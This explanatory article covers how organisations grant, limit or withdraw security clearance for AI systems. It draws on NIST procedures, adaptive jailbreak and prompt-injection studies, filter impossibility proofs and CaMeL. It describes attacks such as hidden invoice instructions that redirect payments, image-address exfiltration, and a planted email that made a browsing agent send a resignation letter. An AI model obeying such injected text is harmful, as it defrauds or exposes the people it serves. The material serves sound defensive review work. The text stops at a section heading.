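# Security clearance decisions for AI systems: go-live, restricted pilots and changes of scope

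## What does a security review of an AI system decide?

A security review of an AI system is an examination of how people could attack or misuse the system, which safeguards stand in their way, and what damage would follow if the safeguards failed. Organisations carry out such reviews before they put a system into use and again when it changes. At the end somebody grants, limits or refuses a clearance: a recorded decision by a named person that a specific AI system may run, for a stated use and period and under stated conditions. (The security clearances that governments give to people who handle secrets are a separate matter.)

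US federal agencies may not run a computer system until a senior official, the authorizing official, has issued an authorization to operate (ATO). The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes those agencies' security standards, describes the decision process in its *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018). Private organisations can choose to follow it too. The framework predates chatbots and agents, but the US Department of Defense's *Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025) applies the same procedure to AI systems.

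### The configured system

A language model alone turns text into more text, but an organisation runs a configured system. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) defines this system as the model together with its prompts, tools, permissions, retrieval sources, memory, workflow, data, safeguards and setting of use. The Department of Defense draws a similar boundary. Its guide requires an authorisation to operate (ATO) for the infrastructure around the model, but not for the model itself, and the security evidence about the model goes into the file for the larger system.

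For example, a company might use the same model in two ways. In the first, an employee pastes in a document and the model returns a summary. In the second, the model works as an agent, a system that takes actions through tools as well as producing text, and it can read suppliers' invoices and send payments. An attacker could hide a sentence in an invoice with instructions to pay a different bank account. This is prompt injection, text in a system's input that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions. If the attack works, the summariser gives the employee a strange or false summary, while the agent sends the company's money to the wrong account.

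Srivastava splits the expected loss from such a failure into factors:

E[loss] = P(failure) × P(harm, given failure) × E[severity, given harm]

Some invented numbers show how expected loss can change while the model's behaviour stays the same. Suppose the model obeys the hidden instruction in 1 of 100 malicious documents, whichever system it is in. For the summariser, perhaps 1 in 20 of those failures leads an employee into a mistake that costs 200 dollars, so the expected loss is 0.01 × 0.05 × 200, or ten cents per malicious document. For the payment agent, 9 in 10 failures might cost 20,000 dollars each, which gives 180 dollars per document. An external control is a limit in ordinary software that the model's output cannot change, such as a rule that rejects payments to accounts not on a list of approved suppliers. If only 1 in 50 of the payment agent's failures still causes the same loss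 with this rule in place, the expected loss falls to 4 dollars per document.

Srivastava presents the formula as an identity for sorting evidence, not for forecasting losses, and nobody has yet tested whether his wider method improves decisions. The formula also covers only harms whose size can be measured. It is still enough for the comparison above, because a test of the model can inform the first factor, while the other two depend on what surrounds the model.

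An AI system can be risky even if it has no tools. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of software that scores job applicants' CVs. A candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve it for interview. The software cannot send anything or make payments, but the attack still works if recruiters rely on the score. Reviewers therefore need to know how people use the output as well as what the software can do by itself.

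### The main threats

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, ranks the risks of applications built on language models. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that the top three risks in the 2026 list are, in order, prompt injection, disclosure of sensitive information and excessive agency. Excessive agency means that a system has more power to act than its task requires. It ranked sixth in the 2025 edition, according to *What Is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI*, from the glossary of the software vendor CyberSaint.

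In a prompt injection attack, the attacker often needs no access to the system beyond getting it to read some text, such as an email, a web page or a CV. Programmers can reliably stop SQL injection, a similar but older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form, by sending commands and data to the database separately. David C explains that a language model has no such separation, because it processes the developer's instructions and a stranger's document as one run of text and predicts what comes next. Filters and special training can make the attack harder, but he expects that it may never have a complete fix. Where the model can call tools, he advises designers to assume the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to those tools.

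**Data leakage.** A system can reveal personal details, passwords or trade secrets in its answers, either because someone attacked it or because it retrieved a document the user had no right to see. The Department of Defense also lists inference attacks, in which an outsider works out confidential information from a model's responses.

**Excessive permissions.** The quickest way to set up an agent is often to give it all the access of the employee it assists. *AI Security Priorities (2026)*, a research agenda for the field, recommends giving the agent a temporary identity with only the permissions its task requires. An agent that only needs to read one folder then cannot delete another, even if it tries to follow instructions in a malicious document.

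**Poisoned data or components.** Attackers can plant material in the data a model learns from or in the documents it later retrieves. They can also tamper with the software libraries and ready-made models developers download. A poisoned component may behave normally in most tests, so its origin matters. The Department of Defense asks for the authorization file to include a model's source, training background and scan results.

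**Misuse by legitimate users.** A clerk with valid access could ask the payment agent to pay a friend's company. The login is genuine, the model follows its instructions and no component fails. Srivastava treats such cases as a separate route to harm because tests that look only for technical failures will miss them. Useful safeguards are those a company would apply to a human clerk, such as spending limits, a second person's approval and records that someone reviews.

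### The possible decisions

A clearance applies to a scope, which is the set of users, data, tools, permissions, inputs and purposes it covers. The table lists the possible decisions, using the payment agent as an invented example.

| Decision | What it permits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Go-live clearance | Full use within the reviewed scope, without the temporary limits of a pilot | All accounts staff use the agent for approved suppliers' invoices |
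| Restricted pilot | Use with limits on users, data, permissions and time while some evidence is missing | Five clerks use it for six weeks, and a clerk releases every payment |
| Re-clearance | Use in a changed or wider scope, after a new decision | The finance team wants the agent to read incoming email too |
| Refusal | No use | The agent could pay any account, and no software outside the model enforces a limit |
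| Withdrawal | No further use under the earlier clearance | The team has switched off the logging that the clearance required |

Each has a counterpart in federal practice. For a new system, an authorization to operate (ATO) approves "going live into production" (NIST, 2021). The counterpart of a pilot is a short authorization to test a system in its real environment before every control is fully in place. For that period, NIST suggests allowing as few users as possible, setting hours of use, logging more heavily, and enabling only the functions that need a live test. It also expects many controls to be working before the test begins. The Department of Defense prescribes a related authorization with conditions for cases where the team skipped steps or lacks adequate evidence, and the team must record the gaps in a plan for correcting them.

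Re-clearance corresponds to what NIST calls reauthorization. The official can order a full new review or a narrower one that fits the event. *AgentRiskBOM (2026)* points out that an agent can need re-clearance even if its model stays the same. A tool that can write as well as read, broader credentials, memory that persists between sessions or one fewer approval step will change what the agent can do. Separate rules cover which changes should require re-clearance.

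Under NIST's framework, an official refuses authorization when the risk is unacceptable and no immediate step would reduce it enough. The system then stays off, or stops if it is already operating. The official or a representative works with the system's owner on a plan to correct the deficiencies, after which the owner can apply again. An official can also rescind an authorization because the owner violated its terms or a wider policy. NIST's example is a failure to maintain effective monitoring, which can occur without an attack.

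Many organisations buy AI systems that others have already reviewed. For federal agencies, NIST provides for an authorization to use, which lets a customer agency rely on the provider's file instead of repeating the whole review. The agency's official still has to check how old the results are and whether the provider tested in a different setting, and still accepts the risk to the agency's own information.

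### From findings to a written decision

Many reviews end in a list of findings. For the payment agent, the findings might be that it obeyed hidden instructions in 3 of 60 test invoices, that its account can read every supplier's bank details, and that the logs omit the content of payment requests. All of this could be accurate and the finance team would still not know whether it may switch the agent on next Monday. The team may treat the report as a formality and launch, or wait for months because nobody has told them which finding prevents the launch. Somebody has to respond to a risk, because identifying it does not by itself make a system more secure (NIST, 2021).

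The decision still requires findings, which in NIST's procedure form one part of an authorization package, alongside a summary, the security and privacy plans, and a plan of action with dates for correcting known weaknesses. The official weighs that package against the organisation's need for the system and its tolerance for risk, neither of which a tester can measure. *AI-GRACE (2026)*, a framework for deploying agents, separates three requirements: technical evidence that the system can do the job within its limits, permission under law, contract and policy, and an accountable decision to accept the remaining risk. An agent can meet one requirement without meeting the others. For example, it can pass every test and still lack permission to handle the data, or have permission while nobody is answerable for the losses it causes.

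The written decision itself can be short. NIST requires it to state whether the system has authorization, on what terms and conditions, until what date, and which events, if any, may trigger a review. Systems under continuous monitoring may have a fixed rhythm of renewed decisions in place of the end date. For the payment agent, a decision on this pattern could read:

- **Decision:** authorized to operate, for invoices from approved suppliers.
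- **Terms and conditions:** the payment system rejects accounts outside the approved list, single payments above 5,000 dollars and daily totals above 20,000; the security team keeps full logs of payment requests.
- **Termination date:** 31 March 2027.
- **Events that trigger a review:** a new tool, a new source of documents, a different model, or any payment that follows an instruction hidden in an invoice.
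- **Risk accepted:** a hidden instruction may still cause the agent to pay an approved supplier too much or twice. The finance director accepts this risk within the daily limit.

NIST does not list the last entry as a separate item for an ATO, because accepting the risk is part of authorizing the system. NIST's glossary defines an ATO as a management decision both to authorize operation and "to explicitly accept the risk" to the organisation, to individuals and to others. Writing the risk out lets a later reader see what the official knew. The system's owner must then acknowledge and carry out the terms, and the official must keep checking that this happens. NIST does not let the official delegate accepting the risk.

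### Accepting a risk

Residual risk is the risk left after counting the controls that reviewers have tested. NIST assumes that some risk remains whatever the response, and lets each organisation decide how much to tolerate. The official can require the team to reduce a risk before launch. If a weakness has no fix, the team can add a compensating control, such as the cap on the agent's daily payments, to make an attack less likely or less damaging.

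An official who accepts a remaining risk writes that the attack may succeed, names the limit on the damage and takes responsibility for the choice. This is different from declaring that the agent "is not vulnerable to prompt injection", a claim that no amount of testing could establish and that a single successful attack through an invoice would refute. If the official records the risk as absent, staff also have no reason to watch for it. Under NIST's procedure, by contrast, an accepted deficiency stays in the assessment report, and staff watch for changes in the threat, the weakness, the likelihood of an attack or its impact.

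Accepting the risk can also be the wrong decision. David C tells security teams and risk owners to treat prompt injection as a residual risk that no product will remove, and adds that a language model may be a poor choice for a system whose security cannot tolerate that risk. A payment agent with a daily cap can be acceptable at a company that could absorb the loss. The same agent with unlimited access to a pension fund probably would not be, even with the same model and test results. *AI-GRACE* also separates an organisation's authorization from any consent that it needs from the people concerned. The finance director can accept a loss of the company's money, but cannot consent on the suppliers' behalf to the exposure of their bank details.

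## Why can no review certify that an AI system is secure?

To certify that an AI system is secure, a review would have to cover every attack that anyone might try while the system runs, but it covers only those that a few people tried over a few weeks. Longer reviews narrow this gap but cannot close it, for reasons of logic, statistics, attackers' behaviour and the theory of computation. The logical reason applies to any computer system, while the results from the theory of computation apply only to filters and under specific assumptions.

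### What observation can show

One successful attack proves that a system is insecure, but no observation can prove that a system is secure. *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) gives a short proof. People want protection for a future with no end date, and a system that has avoided bad outcomes so far may still suffer one later. Nobody can therefore observe that a system will always avoid them. The proof does not depend on a definition of security, only on the assumption that people recognise a bad outcome when one occurs.

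It is generous to assume that every security failure in an AI system will be noticed. If a payment agent pays the wrong account, the real supplier will eventually complain. But if a hidden instruction makes the agent copy bank details into an outgoing message, people may never find out. A year without reported incidents is therefore weaker evidence against leaks than against theft.

The same proof undermines claims that a system is insecure because it lacks some safeguard. To refute "every secure agent has an injection filter", someone would have to find a secure agent without a filter, and nobody can identify a secure agent. New evidence can therefore add a safeguard to the list of requirements but never remove one. Herley's main example is passwords. Standard advice tells users to choose long passwords, never reuse them, never write them down and change them regularly, and he found no organisation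 that supported this advice with evidence of better outcomes. Keeping a separate password of moderate strength for each of 100 accounts would mean memorising 4,525 random bits, which he compares to memorising the first 1,362 places of pi.

Reviewers of AI systems can fall into the same habit and demand a filter, then a second filter, then a warning in the prompt, without learning whether any of them helps. Herley recommends stating the conditions under which a safeguard should make a visible difference. "The filter improves security" is compatible with every possible result, whereas "with the filter on, the agent will obey fewer than half as many of these 300 malicious invoices" could be false. Similarly, a single payment to an unlisted account would refute the claim that "this rule stops every payment to an unlisted account".

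The proof depends on an open-ended future, so part of it does not apply to a claim about a fixed period, and clearances usually have an end date. The claim "No unauthorised payment before 31 March 2027" can be refuted during the period or confirmed on 1 April. But the official has to decide before the period begins, and the confirmation would cover only the attacks that occurred. The same limit applies to a pilot that runs without incident. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) accepts that no method is sure to arrive at the truth about security. It proposes that security claims should improve through counterexamples, as the philosophers Karl Popper and Imre Lakatos described for scientific theories and mathematical theorems. On this view, a reviewer writes a claim precise enough that somebody could find a counterexample, and revises it when somebody does.

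### What a clean test shows

Nobody can observe that a bridge will never fall, either. Engineers live with this because they can estimate failure rates from samples, and testers of AI systems can try to do the same. Suppose they run n independent trials, each with the same unknown probability p of failure. The chance that all n trials pass is (1 − p)^n. If p is large, a clean run would be a strange accident. At a confidence level c, the testers rule out every p for which a clean run has a probability below 1 − c. The highest p that remains is the upper bound on the failure rate:

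(1 − p)^n = 1 − c, and therefore p = 1 − (1 − c)^(1/n)

With 29 clean trials and 95% confidence, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/29), or about 0.098. Lowering the bound tenfold takes about ten times as many trials, and for n clean trials, 3/n is a good approximation of the bound. The table also gives an attacker's chances if the true failure rate equals the figure in the second column.

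| Clean trials | Failure rate is below (95% confidence) | Attacker's chance of at least one success in 100 tries | In 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0.10 | over 99.9% | practically certain |
| 299 | 0.01 | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 2,995 | 0.001 | about 10% | 63% |

The 63% in the middle row comes from the same formula as the bound. At a true rate of 0.01, each try fails with probability 0.99, so 100 independent tries all fail with probability 0.99^100, or about 0.37, and at least one succeeds with probability of about 0.63. At that rate, an attacker who can email 100 invoices at almost no cost will probably get one through, even if the system passed all 299 trials in testing.

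In the invented findings, the payment agent obeyed hidden instructions in 3 of 60 test invoices, a rate of 5% with an upper bound of about 12%. Suppose the team rewrites the agent's instructions, runs 60 new invoices and sees no failures. The upper bound falls to 4.9%, barely below the rate the agent showed before the change. An agent that still failed 5% of the time would pass such a retest about once in 22 attempts. The number of clean trials an official should require depends on how much damage one failure could do. Deciding that number is part of setting the conditions for go-live.

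These figures are valid only if the trials resemble the system's actual use. For ordinary errors, that is often a reasonable assumption. If the testers draw 299 invoices at random from last year's files and the agent reads every amount correctly, the bound of 0.01 reasonably applies to next month's honest invoices, because honest suppliers do not study the agent and adjust their wording.

Attackers look for the inputs that work, so a low average success rate in random tests doesn't show that a system is secure. For example, an agent might always obey hidden instructions written in one style and never obey any others. If that style makes up 1 in 10,000 of the malicious texts a test generator produces, a test with 2,995 random texts has a 74% chance of missing it completely. The test would then put an upper bound of 0.001 on the average success rate, which is correct because the true rate is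 0.0001. But an attacker who finds the style succeeds every time, and can reuse it or sell it.

Attackers also learn from each failure, so their attempts are not independent. Testers can accidentally run trials that are not independent either, since 300 rewordings of ten known attacks are much closer to ten trials than to 300. Srivastava therefore asks reviewers to record the uncertainty of a result and the population, versions and period it holds for. This helps keep the result from being overstated, but the result is still an average over tests that somebody chose, while an attacker looks for the worst case.

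### Attackers who adapt

A defence can perform far worse against the worst-case attack than against the average one. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), a paper by a team that includes researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks. The attacker designs an adaptive attack for one particular defence and revises it after each failure. Some of the defences target prompt injection, and others target jailbreaks, in which the user tries to make a model break its developer's rules. The original evaluations of most of these defences found attack success rates near zero, but they used fixed collections of known attacks or generic automated ones.

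The defences fell into four groups: extra instructions in the prompt, training on known attacks, separate detectors that screen inputs or outputs, and checks that the attacker supposedly does not know about. The team tested all of them with the same basic loop, in which an attacker proposes candidate texts, scores how close each comes to success, keeps the best and revises them. In some experiments the attacker was a program that used search or reinforcement learning (training by reward). The team also held an online competition in which over 500 people attacked the defences by hand.

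Two of the prompting defences let through as few as 1% of attacks in a standard fixed test, but over 95% once the search program adapted to them. For a model trained to resist injection, the rate rose from 2% to 96%. Three of the four detectors failed against more than 90% of adaptive attacks, and the fourth failed against 71%. One hidden check failed 76% of the time against a program with no information about it, and 95% of the time once the attacker knew how it worked. On a selected subset of scenarios, the search program succeeded in 69%, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

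These rates do not rank the defences, since each was tested on its own benchmark. Nasr and colleagues also deliberately gave the attackers plenty of computing power and, for the detectors, the detector's own confidence scores, so the experiments show that these defences can be broken but not how much effort that would take. An ordinary criminal might succeed far less often. The team still considers detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks, though many successful injections read like routine office notes, and a detector strict enough to catch them would also block harmless text. More importantly for a reviewer, a clean score on a fixed test did not predict how well a defence would withstand attack. The team notes that experiments, including its own, can fail to break a defence but "cannot prove that a defense is robust".

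*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) tested complete agents rather than separate defences. In March and April 2025, almost 2,000 people attacked agents built on 22 leading models, competing for $171,800 in prizes. The agents had simulated tools and written rules in each of 44 scenarios. In one, for example, a medical assistant must not disclose another patient's records. Automated judges scored the attempts, and human experts handled appeals. Of about 1.8 million attempts, over 62,000 made an agent break its rules.

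A vendor and an opponent could accurately quote very different success rates from the contest for the same agents, because the rate depends on what is counted. About 3.4% of attempts succeeded. The rate was 12.7% when counted by user session, which can contain several messages, and 100% when counted by target behaviour, because the participants repeatedly made every model violate the rules for every behaviour on the list.

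Attacks hidden in outside material, such as a web page or a log file, succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat. When the attacks aimed to trigger forbidden actions through tools, the rates were 36.8% and 4.2%. A test that covers only what users type would therefore miss the payment agent's greatest weakness, the invoices that outsiders write.

Zou and colleagues then selected 4,700 successful attacks and replayed them against 19 models, including two that had not been in the contest. After one query, models broke the rules for 20% to 60% of the behaviours, and after ten queries the figure approached 100% for most models. The replay exaggerates what a beginner would achieve, because it used only attacks that had already succeeded, but it shows that attacks carry over from one model to another. An attacker can therefore practise on a model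 that anyone can use and then try the result on the target. The models date from spring 2025, but Zou and colleagues found little consistent relation between a model's capability and its resistance to attack, so a system still needs new tests after a switch to a more capable model.

### Safeguards in 2026

Some safeguards have become much harder to break since then. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, reports in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* a fortyfold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI researcher Davies (2025) describes the time needed to jailbreak some models rising from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months. The gains are uneven, since jailbreaks for biological misuse took 5 hours but those for other harmful content took 10 minutes. This suggests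 that developers have concentrated on the dangers they consider worst. Davies also found that capability explains only about a tenth of the variation in models' resistance to jailbreaks, and credits the improvement to engineering work on safeguards. AISI has still found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested.

In February 2026 AISI introduced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A universal jailbreak is a single method that gets a model to comply with most or all forbidden requests in some field. AISI later took six hours to develop one for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but AISI could not check how well the final setup held because the version it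 received had a configuration problem. The software vendor Penligent reports, citing OpenAI's documentation, that AISI also found universal cyber jailbreaks for the next model, GPT-5.6, in every round of testing before launch. OpenAI reproduced and blocked those attacks, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

A more encouraging result came in July 2026 from *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), in which the research nonprofit FAR.AI describes a toolkit that breaks known jailbreaks into building blocks and recombines them automatically. FAR.AI used several hundred thousand prompts to attack four models in fields such as chemical, biological and cyber misuse. It estimated what an attacker would pay to find a jailbreak that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. The estimate for Grok 4.5 was 58 dollars across all fields and 24 dollars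 in cyber alone, and for Gemini 3.1 Pro it was under 300 dollars. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, and FAR.AI estimated that finding a universal jailbreak for either with this toolkit would cost more than 14,000 dollars.

GPT-5.6 failed in every pre-launch round against AISI's specialists but withstood FAR.AI's automated attacks a little later. OpenAI's repairs between the tests may explain part of the difference, and so may the change of attackers. FAR.AI assumed a low-effort attacker, held some attacks back, and found that expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks tenfold for some models. It calls its result "a floor, not a clean bill of health". AISI has found that tests of monitors, the programs that watch an AI system for harmful behaviour, can also be misleading because of the choice of attack policy.

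OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra, its newest flagship, is significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol. Its evidence includes regression tests, which check that old jailbreaks no longer work, and new rounds of attacks by an improved automated attacker. Passing regression tests shows that repairs have lasted but reveals little about undiscovered attacks, so the new rounds matter more. OpenAI is also reporting on its own product. Taken together, the 2026 results support the claim that breaking the best safeguards now takes hours of expert work or thousands of dollars, where it once took minutes. That can deter many attackers, but it does not show that a system is secure.

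### Can developers eliminate prompt injection?

Jailbreak results also do not carry over directly to prompt injection, where the attacker is an outsider rather than the user. In a December 2025 post, David C doubts that prompt injection will ever have a complete fix. He compares the model to a "confused deputy", a program that an outsider tricks into using its special privileges on the outsider's behalf. Programmers can fix a conventional confused deputy, but he considers language models inherently confusable. He also warns against filters that block known bad phrases, since an attacker can reword an instruction endlessly.

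OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) appeared two weeks later and concerns an agent that operates a web browser for its user. OpenAI wrote that prompt injection, like online scams, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and that its nature makes deterministic guarantees challenging. A company has little commercial reason to admit this about its own product, which makes the statement more credible. Both statements are expert judgements, not proofs, and a new kind of model that did separate instructions from data could make them obsolete.

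OpenAI trained a language model to attack its agent, rewarding it for successful attacks. The model could rehearse each attack in a simulator that also showed it the agent's private reasoning, which outsiders can't see. One of the resulting attacks was an email planted in a user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent found the email and sent the chief executive a resignation letter on the user's behalf. OpenAI then trained the agent against attacks of this kind and released the new version to all users. It is optimistic that repeating this cycle will keep reducing the risk.

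David C gives more weight to limits outside the model. He cites a rule from a public discussion between two developers, Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model processing text from some party should have no more privileges than that party while it does so. An agent reading email from strangers would then have no access to sensitive tools, however persuasive the email is. For a security decision, this approach has an advantage over further training because a reviewer can check whether the access has been removed. But it makes the agent less useful, since many people want an agent that can read an email and act on it.

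### What theory proves about filters

Two groups of researchers have proved limits on filters that inspect everything entering or leaving the model, which are an obvious alternative if training cannot guarantee good behaviour.

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) describes three limits of filters that judge what a text means. First, a classic theorem of computer science shows that no algorithm can decide for every possible program whether it will behave in a given way, so a filter cannot correctly judge every piece of code a model might write. Second, if a user and a capable model can communicate in an encoding the filter does not know, harmless-looking text may carry a forbidden meaning. Third, a user can collect several answers, each acceptable by itself, and combine them into something the filter would have blocked.

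These results show that no filter can always be right about meaning, but a filter could still be right most of the time, or could block everything it cannot judge and annoy many honest users. The argument from codes also assumes that the model is capable enough to use them. Restrictions on form avoid the problem entirely. If software accepts only "approve" or "reject" from a model, the reply cannot contain a stolen password, although the model may still choose the wrong word.

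Developers want filters that need much less computation than the model they protect. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that for some language models no such filter on the input can work, because an attacker can easily construct harmful prompts that the filter cannot distinguish from harmless ones. The attacker hides the harmful request in a puzzle that the model has time to solve but the filter does not. The paper also describes a setting in which filtering the output is infeasible.

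The proofs rely on the standard but unproven assumption in cryptography that certain problems are hard to solve. They show that such models exist, not that every commercial model is one or that today's attackers use this method. The argument about input does not apply to a filter as powerful as the model, but such a filter costs far more and, as another language model, would have the weaknesses that Nasr and colleagues exploited. Ball and colleagues conclude that filters with no access to a model's inner workings cannot make it safe.

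Both papers concern programs that must recognise harmful content. A rule that rejects payments to unlisted accounts is much easier to apply, because it only requires comparing an account number with a list. The program doesn't need to examine the invoice or the model's reasoning, or work out who tricked whom.

### Limits that reviewers can prove

Nobody can test every invoice an attacker might write, but a computer can test the rule on accounts and amounts across a wide range. Suppose a company has 400 approved suppliers and limits a single payment to 5,000 dollars. Testing every whole-cent amount up to 10,000 dollars for each supplier means 400 million combinations, which a computer can try within hours. A programmer could also prove the rule correct from its few lines of code. Srivastava gives a similar example of a claim worth testing, that a check on the server rejects refunds over a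 limit whatever the model writes.

Researchers have extended this idea from single rules to whole agents. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025), which David C calls one of the first major publications on this approach, describes a system named CaMeL. One model receives only the user's request and writes a small program to carry it out. A second model, which has no tools, reads untrusted documents and returns pieces of information such as an amount or a date. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of information came from, and checks it against security policies before every action.

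For the payment agent, the steps would be fixed before any model reads an invoice. A hidden instruction could not add a step, and a policy could require account numbers to come from the supplier list, not the invoice. The guarantee reduces what the agent can do. On a common benchmark, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, while an unprotected agent completed 84%. Somebody also has to write sensible policies. The second model can still misreport an amount or write a false summary, so CaMeL would not help the recruiters whose software scores CVs, because that attack changes an opinion without causing a forbidden action.

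Every proof that a system is secure rests on assumptions, and attackers can look for the false ones. *The HACMS program*, a paper on efforts to eliminate exploitable bugs through mathematical proof, discusses CompCert, a compiler (a program that translates code into a form machines can run) whose developers proved that its translations are correct. In 2011 the researcher John Regehr reported 325 bugs in various compilers after testing them with randomly generated programs. The few in CompCert were in a part that the proof did not cover and in its description of the hardware. In the proven middle section, six years of processor time revealed none of the errors that Regehr found in every other compiler he tested.

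Something similar happened with a cipher called DFC. Its designers submitted it to NIST's late-1990s contest for a new US encryption standard, with a proof that it resisted certain attacks under a mathematical model. *Status Report on the First Round* records that other researchers attacked weakened versions of DFC with methods outside the model. The designers agreed that such proofs are not a cure-all beyond their domain but maintained that they add a layer of security. Herley's view is compatible with theirs. He does not object to a proof that a measure is sufficient given stated limits on the attacker, because a successful attack would expose a false assumption.

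A reviewer of the payment agent could therefore sign a statement much stronger than a test result, that the agent cannot pay an unlisted account or more than 20,000 dollars a day, whatever the model writes. The statement would have to list its assumptions: the agent has no other route to the bank, only the people who run the payment software can change its limits, and the supplier list is correct. A fraudster could make the last assumption false without touching the AI system, by sending a forged letter that persuades a clerk to change a supplier's bank details. The agent would then pay the fraudster, up to the daily limit, without breaking any of the proven rules.

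## What should be shown before an AI system gets full go-live clearance?

Evidence for go-live clearance must cover every user and all the data in the system's scope. It can show that particular kinds of damage are impossible under stated assumptions, or rarer than a stated rate in tests. It can also show that staff will notice and stop an attack that succeeds anyway, but it cannot show that the system is secure.

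Srivastava's Risk-Based Evaluability Design (R-BED) details how such evidence could lead to a decision. It is one independent researcher's proposal from November 2026, and nobody has validated it. He describes most of its parts as standard practice, and specialists still have to do the security testing. R-BED is useful here because it provides rules for decisions that official guidance mostly leaves to the authorizing official case by case.

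A hypothetical document assistant answers questions from a company's 900 employees. It searches 40,000 internal documents and links to the passages it used in each answer. It can't send email, open web pages or change files.

### Fix the system and list what it can do

Before testing, the team records the exact version of every part of the configured system and stops changing the system. If a supplier replaces the model halfway through a two-week test, the first week's results apply to a system that no longer exists. A company that rents its model can ask the supplier to keep one version available. The US Department of Defense (DoD) also asks for a software bill of materials, which lists the components inside a program. In an outline of new guidance for AI systems, NIST (2026) warns that ordinary configuration records may omit machine-learning libraries and model files.

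The team also sets the scope. All employees may use the document assistant to find and summarise documents in the general document store. Personnel files are excluded, and managers may not use the answers to make decisions about employees.

Next, the team lists everything the system can read and every action it can cause. Srivastava calls the permitted part of this list the authority envelope. It specifies which tools and data the system may use, which actions need a person's approval, and what the system may remember or pass on to other agents. It also includes a grade for how hard each action would be to undo. Sending money is harder to undo than saving a draft, for example, because money sent to a fraudster usually can't be recovered.

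A system that only reads can still do irreversible harm. If it shows a confidential contract to an employee who should not see it, the disclosure cannot be undone. R-BED calls a possible consequence "high-consequence" if it is severe or irreversible. Better safeguards do not change this classification, because it determines how much evidence the safeguards need.

The list should include indirect routes. The document assistant has no tool for sending messages, but the team still has to test whether it can send anything outside the company, because its answers appear in a browser. If an answer contains an image stored on an outside website, the browser may request that image automatically. An attacker's hidden instruction could make the model put confidential text into the image's address, and the website's owner could then read that text in the server's logs.

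Each agent also needs its own account. If several agents share one login, nobody can tell from the logs which one opened a file. Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents* describes a NIST proposal to give agents separate identities instead of shared credentials. The DoD requires a security agreement for connections to systems outside the authorized boundary, partly so that defenders do not mistake the AI system's activity for an intruder's.

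### Write claims that can fail

The team then turns its list of possible damage into claims that a test could refute. For the document assistant, it might write:

- The search service never returns text from a document that the employee may not open.
- No answer makes an employee's browser contact an address outside the company.
- Instructions hidden in a document change the substance of the answer in at most 5% of the red team's attempts.

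A single counterexample would refute the claim about permissions or the claim about outside addresses, while the claim about hidden instructions allows some failures. Testers have to check all these claims against everything the system did to produce an answer. For example, the assistant could retrieve a restricted budget and use it to work out a reply without quoting it, and a tester who read only the reply would see nothing wrong.

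Some harm can occur even if every claim holds. Suppose somebody accidentally shared a folder of salary data with the whole company years ago. Employees never found it, but the assistant now finds it for them in seconds without breaking any permission. R-BED distinguishes harm caused by intended behaviour from technical failures and calls for separate evidence about it. Here, the team could search the store before launch for sensitive documents that too many people can open.

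### Set the limits before the tests

The 5% limit has to be on record before the first test, so that the team can't choose a limit to fit the result. Under R-BED, a claim about a rate has support only if the upper bound of the result, not just the observed rate, is within the limit. If 7 of 300 hidden instructions succeed, the observed rate is 2.3% and the upper bound at 95% confidence is 4.3%, which is within the limit. If 10 succeed, the observed rate of 3.3% is also within the limit, but the upper bound is 5.6%, so the claim lacks support. Both bounds apply only to attacks like those in the test.

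The limit should depend on how much harm the organisation can tolerate. Suppose employees ask the document assistant 2,000 questions a day. If 0.1% of the answers disclosed a restricted document, there would be two disclosures a day, and ruling out even that rate would take almost 3,000 trials without a disclosure. A company that cannot tolerate two disclosures a day should not rely on the model to withhold restricted documents. The search service can instead check each employee's permissions before passing any text to the model. A script can then test that service for every pair of employee and document, 36 million in all, without running the model.

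A low average rate also does not rule out a disaster. Srivastava asks for at least one stress scenario for every high-consequence entry, in which the team assumes a severe but plausible event and works out whether the organisation could withstand it. For the document assistant, the scenario might be that the permission table fails to load and the search service treats every document as public.

After the tests, each claim gets one of four statuses:

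- **Supported (bounded):** the evidence is adequate for the tested versions, population, period and conditions.
- **Refuted:** the evidence shows a violation of a required condition or control.
- **Unresolved:** crucial evidence is missing, weak or too uncertain.
- **Not applicable:** a written reason, open to review, explains why the claim does not apply.

A claim can be unresolved even when a report shows zero failures, so readers can easily mistake "unresolved" for "safe". If the team tests 20 answers for outside images and finds no problem, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14%. If nobody tests for images, the report also shows zero failures. R-BED therefore prohibits full deployment while a high-consequence claim is unresolved. An unresolved claim doesn't mean that the system is dangerous, but the team must collect more evidence or add a limit that makes the question irrelevant.

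### Attack the system and its safeguards

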